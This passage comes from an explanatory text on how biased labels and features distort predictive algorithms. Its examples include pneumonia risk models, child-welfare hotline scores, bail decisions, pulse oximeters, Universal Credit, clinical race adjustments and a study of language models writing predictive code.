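| Human reviewers | 1,350 | 400 | 30% |
| Language model | 2,080 | 370 | 18% |

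Agreement of 90% sounds high, but the model labels 730 more notes than the reviewers and finds 30 fewer true cases.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to disagree with the reviewers whether they are right or wrong. A strong model might instead disagree mostly when the reviewers are wrong. Its labels would then be more accurate than theirs, but a test of agreement would still count each correction as an error. To tell these situations apart, the agency would need evidence from a source other than the model or the reviewers, such as later hospital records for a sample of the children.

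## Correcting for past decisions that changed or hid the outcome

An accurately recorded label can still mislead, because earlier decisions affect which outcomes happen and which are observed. Past help or punishment can change the outcome (decision dependency), as when a family stops being reported because a caseworker visited. A decision can also prevent anyone from seeing the outcome (selective labels), as when a bank refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

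### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, helped develop models to advise doctors on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. In 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, a neural network assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. A second model, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

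Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but they told the team that patients with asthma probably did die less often than other pneumonia patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana gives their explanation. Hospitals probably admitted patients with asthma at once, sometimes directly to intensive care. These patients also tend to notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. A hospital that relied on the model for admissions might have sent them home, even though earlier patients with asthma had survived largely because doctors admitted them.

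The team judged the neural network too risky to use and chose a less accurate model that was easier to inspect. Caruana (2017) explains that even if the team had removed the asthma pattern, it could not have known what similar patterns remained in the network.

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this problem *target specification bias*, a mismatch between the outcome that decision-makers want to predict and the outcome that the labels represent. The doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, but the labels reflected the care that each patient actually received. This was not label error, because the deaths were counted correctly. It also differs from using cost as a proxy for illness, because the label and the outcome of interest were both deaths. Tal argues that,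 for this reason, picking a better label cannot fully solve the problem.

Tal compares the task to building atomic clocks. Physicists define the second by a caesium atom free from all outside influences, which no laboratory can produce. They therefore vary the density of atoms in a clock, predict how it would run at zero density, and include the remaining uncertainty in its stated accuracy. Developers could likewise estimate how far their labels depart from the situation that doctors care about, and include that gap in the accuracy they report.

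Developers would first have to decide which hypothetical level of care to use as the standard. "The same care for everyone" could mean intensive care for all or treatment at home for all, and patients with asthma might do well under the first and badly under the second. For an admission decision, the relevant risk is the risk at home, because patients go home if the hospital doesn't admit them.

### Risk without help and recorded risk

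Statisticians write X for a person's features and Y for the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have without the intervention, and Y(1) is the outcome with it. Two averages are then easy to confuse:

- E[Y | X] is the expected recorded outcome for people with features X, given whatever officials did in the past.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the expected outcome for the same people if nobody had intervened.

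Standard training estimates the first. Suppose that families have a 30% risk of a new report to a child-welfare hotline without help and a 10% risk with it, and that the agency helped half of them regardless of risk. The recorded rate is:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

A worker who reads the model's 20% as the risk of doing nothing will underestimate that risk by a third. Zhang and Coston used almost the same values to generate artificial hotline records. For the real records from Allegheny County, they estimate the risk at 30% without an investigation and 20% with one, and they give a recorded rate of 25%.

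If the agency had helped every kind of family equally often and with equal effect, the scores would be too low but the ranking would be right. The ranking can reverse when the agency concentrates its help on the families at greatest risk, as in this invented example.

| | Type A families | Type B families |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without help | 40% | 20% |
| Risk with help | 10% | 10% |
| Share that received help | 90% | 10% |
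| Recorded rate | 13% | 19% |

A model trained on these records would rank type B first. If the agency then moved its help from type A to type B, the rate among type A families would rise from 13% towards 40%. This problem is worse when past decisions were good, because the families that most needed help then have the records that look best.

Risk without help is the right target if the aim is to reach the people in most danger. If the aim is to do the most good with limited places, the agency needs to estimate the reduction in risk, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], which is 30 percentage points for type A and 10 for type B. Both aims favour type A here, but they can conflict, as with the heart patient whom a care programme could barely help.

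### Training on cases that received no help

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose training the model only on people who did not receive the intervention. Under certain assumptions, their recorded outcomes reveal the risk without help for everyone with the same features:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, no intervention]

In the table, the families without help have rates of 40% and 20%, so a model trained on them ranks type A first.

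Developers can also reweight these cases. Only one in ten type A families went without help, so each one that did counts as ten. Nine in ten type B families went without help, so each of those counts as about 1.1. The weighted group then has the same mix of families as the whole population. Reweighting doesn't change the rate within each type, but it can stop a simple model from fitting mainly the types of family that officials usually left alone. Coston and colleagues found that it didn't improve their model, probably because they had plenty of data and a flexible method.

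Both approaches assume that the records include every factor that influenced officials' decisions and also relates to the outcome. Suppose 100 families have identical records, but in 40 of the cases the caller sounded frightened and nobody wrote that down. Without an investigation, the risk of a new report is 60% for those 40 families and 10% for the other 60, or 30% overall. Staff investigate 30 of the 40 and 10 of the 60. That leaves 60 uninvestigated families: 10 with a frightened caller, of whom 6 have a new report, and 50 others, of whom 5 do. A model trained on these 60 families would estimate the risk at 11 in 60, or 18%, instead of 30%. Nobody could detect this error from the records, because they don't include how the caller sounded.

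Officials must also have left some cases of every kind without help. The pneumonia data probably don't meet this condition. If doctors admitted every patient with asthma, the data contain no outcomes for patients with asthma who were sent home, and a model that predicts those outcomes is extrapolating from people without asthma. Caruana notes in his slides that collecting the missing data would be unethical. Coston and colleagues suggest removing such cases, because staff already know what to do with them. That works if the hospital keeps admitting patients with asthma by a fixed rule and doesn't use the model for them.

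A less obvious assumption is that helping one person does not change another's outcome. This is plausible for most child-welfare investigations, but less so for a job-training scheme whose graduates take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers.

### Testing the remedy on hotline calls

Coston and colleagues tried the method on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline, each with over 1,000 features. The county's own tool used removal from home as its label, but this was observed only for investigated cases, so they could not use it to estimate a child's risk when no one investigates. To correct for past decisions, they instead used a new report within six months, a label that the county had dropped for other faults.

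One study compared a standard model, trained on all calls about children, with a model trained only on calls that staff had not investigated. The standard model appeared to perform better when tested against the recorded outcomes. But those outcomes include children whose risk had fallen because of an investigation, so this test penalises a model for correctly predicting what would have happened without the investigation. The two models appeared to perform equally well when tested only on uninvestigated calls. That test is also unreliable, because the calls staff investigate tend to differ from those they don't.

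The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened to every child without an investigation. Each investigated call counts as its predicted risk. Each uninvestigated call counts as:

predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance of no investigation

Suppose the predicted risk is 30% and staff leave half of such calls uninvestigated. A call followed by a new report counts as 0.3 + 0.7/0.5, or 1.7, and a call without one counts as 0.3 − 0.3/0.5, or −0.3. If 30% of such calls lead to a new report, these values average 0.3, though they make no sense for a single child. If the predicted risk is wrong, the second term corrects the average. Statisticians call the method *doubly robust* because the average is right if either the risk predictions or the estimated chances of investigation are right.

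On this test, the model trained on uninvestigated calls performed better, and the standard model underestimated the risk. The test still assumes that staff had no unrecorded reasons for investigating. Coston and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the data cover most of the information staff use, including their own ratings of risk and danger, but they acknowledge that nobody can verify it.

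Later removals provide a more independent check. If each model had selected half of the calls for investigation, about the share that staff chose, the standard model would have caught just over half of the cases that ended in removal, and the other model would have caught 73%. In ranking investigated children by their chance of removal, the standard model did slightly worse than random guessing (0.48, where 0.5 is chance), and the other reached 0.62. Even 0.62 is weak, and removals are themselves decisions that can be wrong. But the standard model's result is hard to defend, since it tended to give low scores to the children caseworkers later worried about most.

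Past decisions that change outcomes can also distort fairness tests. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where everyone who receives tutoring passes an exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without a tutor, and 20 of the boys who would fail receive tutoring. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor flags 40 boys and 40 girls. By the recorded results, 20 of the 80 boys who passed were false alarms, a rate of 25%, compared with none of the 60 girls who passed. The tutoring prevented those 20 predicted failures, but an auditor might conclude that the model is unfair to boys. In Coston and colleagues' experiments, a standard method for equalising such measures sometimes made the underlying disparity larger.

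### Outcomes that nobody saw

Court records show attendance only for released defendants, so a model trained on them estimates the risk of missing court among people whom judges chose to release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, write this as P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the decision allowed the outcome to be seen. Users usually want P(Y | X), the risk among everyone with features X.

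Suppose judges release 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 of the 60 miss court, a rate of 20%. If a database records "no missed hearing" for the 40 who stayed in jail, the rate appears to be 12%, and the selective labels problem has become one of decision dependency. If judges had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 40 had missed court, to 52%, if all of them had.

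Assumptions can narrow that range. If jailed defendants were at least as likely as released ones to miss court, but no more than twice as likely, the rate would lie between 20% and 28%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers how to judge whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. It derives only ranges when the human also acted on unrecorded information. To get a single estimate, it assumes, much as Coston and colleagues do, that nothing unrecorded links the decision to the outcome and that every kind of person had some chance of release.

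Analysts often fill in each missing outcome using released people with similar records. This assumes that the judge saw no good reason for jail beyond what the records show. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that ignoring such reasons makes both the predictions and the tests of them misleading. They note that the same problem arises in medical diagnosis, hiring, education and tax audits. It also affects tests of newer AI systems, where, as D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data come from the decision process that the AI is supposed to improve.

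Standard corrections can fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. If all judges jail defendants with a certain combination of charges, there are no released cases to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose adding experts' decisions to the training data where the experts consistently agree. This makes sense if doctors all send the same patients to intensive care for good reasons, but if judges agree because they share a prejudice, the model will reproduce it.

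The most reliable remedy is to observe some of the missing outcomes. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, much as the IRS audits some taxpayers at random, and accept the extra defaults in exchange for better data. Courts can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges release more people than others, so their cases show outcomes for some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained.

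### Using differences between judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses differences in leniency between decision-makers in a method called *contraction*. It starts with the people released by the most lenient decision-maker, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and would jail the 10 riskiest. If 6 of those 10 missed court, the remaining 80 include 12 who did. With 80 releases each, the algorithm has 12 missed hearings and the strict judge has 14. All the outcomes in this comparison are known, because the lenient judge released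 everyone the algorithm would jail. The comparison also remains sound if judges noticed things that the records leave out.

Contraction requires the two judges' caseloads to be comparable, and the lenient judge must have enough cases for the difference to be more than luck. It can show that an algorithm chooses well when it jails more people than the lenient judge did, but not what would happen if the algorithm released defendants whom even that judge jailed.

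*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly means missing court, the label used for New York. These figures are less certain than the results of a contraction test, because the simulation releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, and their outcomes have to be estimated.

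A judge may also have reasons for a decision that the label does not cover. Suppose a judge jails someone who is likely to attend court but has threatened a witness. If the only label is failure to appear, that decision seems to be a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked whether the algorithm's gains came with worse results on other things judges care about. They found reductions in every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

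Other settings can use a similar check. For example, a hospital that ranks patients by one outcome can test whether its choices make any other recorded outcome worse. But such a test covers only what the records contain. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) notes that judges may be more lenient towards young defendants or those with unusual family circumstances, and that researchers do not know what these preferences are. It therefore tries to separate preferences from *systematic prediction mistakes*, in which a judge misestimates how likely a group of defendants with the same recorded characteristics is to miss court.

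The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested for such mistakes in 758,027 New York City decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, the standard economic model of someone who weighs the likely results of each choice. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that better predictions could help, but it does not prove that most judges made mistakes. Rambachan also stressed that replacing judges with algorithms would not necessarily be an improvement, because that depends on the justice system's goals.

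### Language models asked to build a predictor

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models notice decision dependency when asked to build a predictive system. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset, ten example rows and a request for code. The tasks were to predict new reports to a child-welfare hotline, patients' medical costs and jobseekers' earnings. In each case, an intervention (an investigation, a care programme or job training) had affected some of the outcomes. They mentioned in the child-welfare prompt that investigations came with referrals to family services such as counselling and home visits.

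The researchers accepted three solutions. The code could train only on people without the intervention, reweight those people, or include the intervention as a feature and set it to "none" when making predictions. The table shows how often the code used one of these.

| Models and instructions | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
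| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six earlier models, plain description of the setting | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, plain description of the setting | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Six earlier models, full instructions | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Five newer models, full instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plain description explained how the agency would use the score and that the intervention might change later outcomes. The full instructions also specified the target, the assumption that past decisions had no unrecorded reasons, and the training procedure. For the newer models, the few sentences of plain description worked almost as well as the full instructions, so these models could evidently apply the method but often did not unless prompted. The high figure for the employment dataset may partly reflect the models' familiarity with it, because causal inference researchers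 have used it for decades.

Without guidance, the newer models often described the problem in their explanation but did not correct for it in the code. This happened in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. Of the 86 child-welfare responses with this problem, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate risk without an investigation. These responses arguably did what the user asked, since the prompt requested a model of new reports and did not specify under what conditions, and a careful analyst would know from the warning what to fix. But analysts tend to follow an AI agent's choice of outcome, and an agency may keep the code without the warning.

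How much the error matters in practice also varies. In the healthcare data, about 0.9% of records belonged to patients in the care programme. Even if the programme had cut each of those patients' costs by $10,000, the average recorded cost would be only about $90 too low, although the error could be much larger for the kinds of patient who often enrol. In the child-welfare data, staff investigated 51% of the cases and the investigations cut the risk by 20 percentage points, so the average recorded risk was about 10 points too low. The 23% success rate in child welfare is therefore more worrying than the 2% in healthcare.

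The researchers scored the responses with Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 11 models they tested, and checked samples by hand. Its scores for whether the newer models' code addressed the problem matched the hand checks in 104 of 105 cases. The researchers did not run the code or observe analysts using it, and the child-welfare and healthcare records were artificial.

When the prompt told the models to train on people without the intervention, nearly all of them did so. But among the responses with correct code, the earlier models named an assumption behind the method in only 2% of cases, and the newer models in 21%. An analyst could therefore receive correct code without learning that its predictions will be wrong if caseworkers based their decisions on information they didn't record.

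## Measuring the inputs: features that are less accurate for some groups

The corrections for past decisions compare people with similar records, so they work only if the records describe people accurately. Features, like labels, can be wrong, and they are often less accurate for one group than for another.

Errors in features affect predictions differently from errors in labels. Suppose a numeric label, such as days in hospital next year, is randomly too high for some patients and too low for others. These errors largely cancel out over thousands of training cases, so predictions stay right on average. Random errors in a feature do not cancel out this way, because a new patient's score depends on that patient's own reading. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, note that errors in an input at best weaken its estimated effect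 and at worst distort it unpredictably.

Feature errors can be easier to notice than label errors. If a feature is noisy for one group and the labels are sound, predictions on held-out data will be less accurate for that group. But lower accuracy alone doesn't establish the cause, since that group's outcomes may be harder to predict.

### How noise weakens a prediction

The classical model of measurement error is the one that Jacobs and Wallach apply to height:

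measured value = true value + noise

The noise averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. The *reliability ratio* is the share of the variation in measured values that comes from real differences between people:

reliability ratio = variance of true values / variance of measured values

With a ratio of 0.5, half of the variation is noise. Many people with very high readings are then less ill than they seem, so the best prediction moves each reading back towards the group's average:

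prediction = group average + reliability ratio × (measured value − group average)

Suppose a hospital uses a blood test to predict how ill patients are and selects those whose predicted illness is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. Two groups are equally ill, but the test's reliability is 0.9 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. If one patient from each group is truly 2 standard deviations above average, both patients' readings will average 2, but their predictions will average 1.8 (0.9 × 2) and 1.0 (0.5 × 2). The hospital will usually select the first patient and miss the second.

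This calculation assumes that each group has its own model, or that a shared model can weight the test differently for each group. If the hospital fits one model to two groups of equal size without recording each patient's group, the test gets a single weight of about 0.64. Each patient's prediction then averages 1.3. The table assumes that illness and noise follow a bell curve.

| | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.5 |
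|---|---|---|
| Separate models: chance of selecting the very ill patient | 84% | 16% |
| Separate models: share of the whole group selected | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| One model: chance of selecting the very ill patient | 16% | 37% |
| One model: share of the whole group selected | 1.3% | 4.9% |

The true value is above the cut-off for 6.7% of each group. The single model selects more people from the second group because that group's noisier readings are more spread out, which puts more of them above the cut-off by chance. The model is also no longer calibrated. It predicts 1.6 for a reading of 2.5 in both groups, but the true values of patients with that reading average 2.25 in the first group and 1.25 in the second.

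Neither approach can recover information that the test did not capture. Repeating the test can help. If the noise is independent each time, the average of nine readings has a reliability of 0.9 in the second group.

### Blood oxygen and skin tone

Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through it, tend to give higher readings on darker skin. Researchers compared oximeter readings with blood samples from patients at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from White patients. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

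Those comparisons used race as a proxy for skin colour. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) instead measured skin tone with an optical instrument. They tested five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to covid patients at home, on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. At the same true oxygen level, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

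Under NHS guidance, patients at home were to seek medical help if their pulse oximeter reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues calculated how often the devices showed more than 94% when the true blood oxygen level was 92% or less. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for patients with light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with dark skin.

A small shift can have a large effect when many readings fall close to the cut-off. Suppose some patients all have a true level of 92%, and a device's readings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the readings average 92.5% on light skin, about 16% will be above the 94% cut-off. If they average 94% on dark skin, half will be.

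The higher readings also meant fewer false alarms for patients with darker skin. All five devices read too low at high oxygen levels, so a higher reading could be more accurate at those levels. The current international standard relies on a single figure for overall error, and this figure did not vary consistently with skin tone. All the patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the bias worse, so the gap may be smaller among people at home.

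A hospital model that used these pulse oximeter readings to prioritise patients would tend to rank someone with dark skin as healthier than someone with light skin and the same blood oxygen. Developers could subtract a constant bias if they knew each patient's skin tone, but this bias varied with the device and the oxygen level. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, found that readings for Black patients were more biased and noisier, and subtracting the bias would not remove the noise.

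How much harm the errors cause is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found fairly consistent evidence that patients with undetected low oxygen do worse, but insufficient evidence for firm conclusions about how the harm differs by race.

*Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance from the FDA, the US medical regulator, proposes stricter tests. According to Martin and colleagues, manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, whereas the international standard requires only ten people and doesn't mention skin tone. But they point out that the draft would still accept a 1.5-point difference between light and dark skin, the top of the range they found. The guidance would not be binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor reported in *FDA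 to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) that finalising it was a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, to be done if resources permit.

### Two wages in one month

A feature can also be wrong because of the period it covers. Universal Credit, a UK benefit for people on low incomes, depends on a claimant's earnings in each monthly "assessment period", which starts on a date set by the claim. Jacobs and Wallach describe a claimant who receives £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April. If both dates fall in the same assessment period, the system records a monthly income of £2,000.

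Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* explains that when payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, some employers paid claimants early, and the system counted those claimants' income twice in some months and not at all in others.

Over two months the errors in recorded income cancel out, but the errors in payments may not. Suppose a simplified benefit pays £1,500 a month, minus 60p for every pound earned above £300. Someone who earns £1,000 a month should receive £1,080 a month, or £2,160 over two months. If both wages count towards the first month, the payments are £480 and £1,500, or £1,980 in total. The claimant loses £180 because the £300 allowance goes unused in the month with no recorded wage.

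Universal Credit calculates an entitlement rather than making a prediction, but a model that used the same monthly figures to predict rent arrears would have the same errors, and they would keep affecting the same people, those whose payday is close to the end of their assessment period. Jacobs and Wallach argue that a reliability test could have revealed the problem in advance. The developers could have changed the start date of the assessment period and checked whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same.

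In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the treatment of these claimants so irrational as to be unlawful. According to Hall, in *UC and 'double payment' of wages*, the government's mistake was providing no other way to calculate their earnings. Since November 2020, officials have been able to move one of the two payments to a different assessment period if this gives a more accurate result, as the charity CPAG explains.

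### Arrest history

The COMPAS risk tool uses criminal history as an input, and many similar tools count past arrests. Differences in policing distort these counts just as they distort arrest labels. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one district and a quarter in another. Two past arrests then represent about four offences for a person in the first district and eight for a person in the second. A model that uses only the number of arrests gives both people the same score, which overestimates the first person's risk relative to the second's.

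Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research on drug deliveries in Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and arrested a larger share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the White people who did. They also cite a study in which the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after researchers used mobile phone movements to account for how much people sped.

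When the feature and the label are both arrests, a standard accuracy test can hide the feature's lower accuracy for some groups. People who stay in a heavily policed district are more likely to be arrested both before and after the prediction. Past arrests therefore predict future arrests partly because the same districts remain heavily policed, which makes past arrests look more informative about offending than they are.

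Leaving out arrest history would discard useful information, since people who offend more often tend to have more arrests. Adding the district as a feature instead means the model can give each arrest less weight where police make more of them, but whether this works depends on the label.

### Using race to offset poor data

Medical researchers disagree about whether to make a similar correction by adding a patient's race to the formulas doctors use to estimate risk. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue that this can help when a feature is less reliable for one group. Their example is family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide whom to screen. Earlier studies found that White patients' family histories are better known and documented. If a Black patient's record shows no family history,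 it may be because nobody asked or the patient didn't know.

The researchers used data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69.1% of whom were Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% versus 4.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the cancer within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%).

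They then compared two models that used age, sex, family history, past screening and lifestyle. One ignored race, while the other included it and let family history have a different weight for each group. In the race-blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. In the race-adjusted model, it multiplied them by 1.80 for White participants and by 1.02, which is almost no difference, for Black participants.

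The race-blind model underestimated the risk of Black participants and overestimated that of White participants, and the race-adjusted model was better calibrated for both. Race adjustment raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Ranking improved much less. Given one Black participant who developed cancer and one who did not, the race-blind model gave the first a higher risk 60.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the race-adjusted model.

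The case for removing race is that these adjustments have often worked against the patients whose data they were supposed to correct. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warn that the adjustments may steer doctors' attention and health resources towards White patients and away from minority groups. For example, a kidney formula that many US laboratories used until the early 2020s raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, which made their disease look milder. In the United States, adults can generally start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got about 21 and had to wait longer to start.

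Zink and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that some adjustments rely on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that doctors have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences. They argue for testing each formula before removing race from it. In their example, removing race could lead doctors to recommend fewer Black patients for screening.

A rough calculation suggests, however, that missing family histories explain only a small part of their result. If a family history multiplies the risk by 1.8, and one in ten Black participants who reported none actually had one, the average risk in that group would be only 1.08 times what it would be if none of them had one (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.8). But among participants with no reported family history, the model's estimated odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants. Zink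 and colleagues attribute this difference to several causes, including access to care and screening.

Missing reports also cannot explain why a reported history made so little difference for Black participants. Under the same assumptions, a reported history would still multiply their risk by about 1.67 (1.8 divided by 1.08). Mistaken reports, or extra screening of people with a known family history, might explain the rest of the gap. The study is therefore good evidence that adding race improved this model's calibration, but weaker evidence that poor records were the main reason.

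This weakness supports the critics' case. If race is mostly a proxy for screening and access to care, a formula could use those directly, although the researchers' results held up after they added income, education and insurance. Race is also a crude guide to data quality. The race-adjusted model adds almost nothing to the predicted risk of a Black patient who knows for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer, much as the very ill patient in the poorly measured group got a prediction of only 1.0. By a rough calculation from the published odds ratios, her overall score would be lower than in the race-blind model, even though the adjustment raises the scores of Black patients who report no family history.

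The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the colorectal and kidney adjustments had opposite effects on Black patients' access to care. A hospital that cannot soon collect better family histories has a reasonable case for using the colorectal adjustment. That case depends on an accurate label. The study's label was mostly accurate because it combined cancer registries and death records with follow-up surveys. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not improve predictions if the label is biased.

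### When another feature makes decisions worse

Developers often include every available feature, assuming that useful ones improve the model and useless ones do no harm. In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024), Nyarko says that researchers with this attitude would want to use shoe size or the price of coffee if it predicted reoffending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when a label is biased, adding a feature can improve predictions of the label but worsen predictions of the construct it is meant to measure.

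Let Y be the label, Y\* the construct, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that developers might add. Leaving out Z gives better predictions of Y\* if, among people with the same X, Z is related to Y and Y\* in opposite directions on average:

Cov(Z, Y | X) > 0 and Cov(Z, Y\* | X) < 0, or the reverse

The same is true if Z affects the predictions but is unrelated to Y\* among people with the same X. This version assumes that the prediction is linear in Z and that accuracy is measured by average squared error. If the label differs from the construct only by random noise, the usual advice is right and more features generally help.

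Suppose an office can supervise 100 of 200 people who each have one past arrest. Half live in a heavily policed district and half in a lightly policed one. One arrest in the heavily policed district usually reflects fewer offences, so fewer of the 200 who live there reoffend.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People with one past arrest | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 30 | 40 |
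| Share of reoffenders whom police arrest | 80% | 40% |
| People with a new arrest | 24 | 16 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives everyone a 20% risk, so the office has to choose at random. On average, its 100 choices include 20 people with a new arrest and 35 who reoffend. If developers add the district, the model predicts 24% for the heavily policed district and 16% for the other, so the office supervises everyone in the first. Its choices now include 24 people with a new arrest and 30 who reoffend. Adding the district improves predictions of the label but leads the office to supervise fewer of the people it wants to reach.

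When the label is new arrests, adding the district as an input makes the model raise the scores of people who live in heavily policed areas. The district was supposed to let the model discount arrests in those areas.

Developers can calculate from their own data how Z relates to the label, but they usually have to assume how it relates to the construct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested a range of assumptions using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, with real data on new arrests and simulated reoffending. Leaving out location worked better if, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, and including it worked better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Developers can use this method to find out what they would have to assume to justify including location, but not to test whether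 the assumption is true.

The researchers also compared a simpler and a fuller model for the care programme that ranked patients by cost. In that setting, later health records measure the construct more closely than cost does. The researchers trained both models to predict future cost, using the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The fuller model had 150 predictors, including past costs, age, sex and race. The simpler one had 128, all about current health.

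They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The simpler model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tested, and it also selected more Black patients. This gives some support to Milliman's decision to leave past costs out of its risk models, although Milliman had different reasons.

The researchers removed past costs and demographic details together, so the comparison does not show which of these predictors caused the harm. Race plausibly contributed. Because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, a model that predicts cost from race and health could learn to give them lower scores. In the cancer study, by contrast, adding race raised Black patients' scores. The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since it includes only diagnosed illness.

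Training on a better label would deal with the problem more directly. If collecting one for everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a smaller group and using that group to test which features to keep. A hospital could have doctors assess 500 patients in person, then check whether including past costs makes a model better or worse at ranking those patients by need.

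## Testing a label before the system is used

Having doctors examine 500 patients is slow and expensive, so a hospital should first run the checks that need no new data. A sensible order is to write down the choice of label, compare which patients each label selects, test for unintended predictions, calculate how much label error the results can tolerate, and only then collect a better measure.

### Step 1: Write down the decision, the construct and the candidate labels

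As well as ranking child-welfare cases, Allegheny County also ranks homeless people for housing services, using the Allegheny Housing Assessment. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) describes this tool as adding up three predictions about a person's next 12 months: that they will receive inpatient mental health care, enter jail, and visit an emergency room at least four times.

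A written record for such a tool would include the decision (who gets the next free place), the construct (perhaps the harm a person would suffer over the next year without housing) and every label that staff considered. The team can then go through the five sources of "target variable bias" that *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies. The examples in the table are invented.

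| Source of bias | Question for the team | Example for housing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Does the label differ systematically from the construct? | Someone who avoids hospitals can be very ill and have no emergency visits |
| Intervention effects | Did past decisions change the outcome? | People who received housing made fewer emergency visits afterwards |
| Selective labels | Does the outcome exist only for people who received a certain decision? | Only people with a home can keep it for a year |
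| Selection bias | Did past decisions favour some kinds of people? | The county housed most families, so few records show how families fare without housing |
| Confounding | Did officials act on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome? | Caseworkers housed people who looked frail but did not note it |

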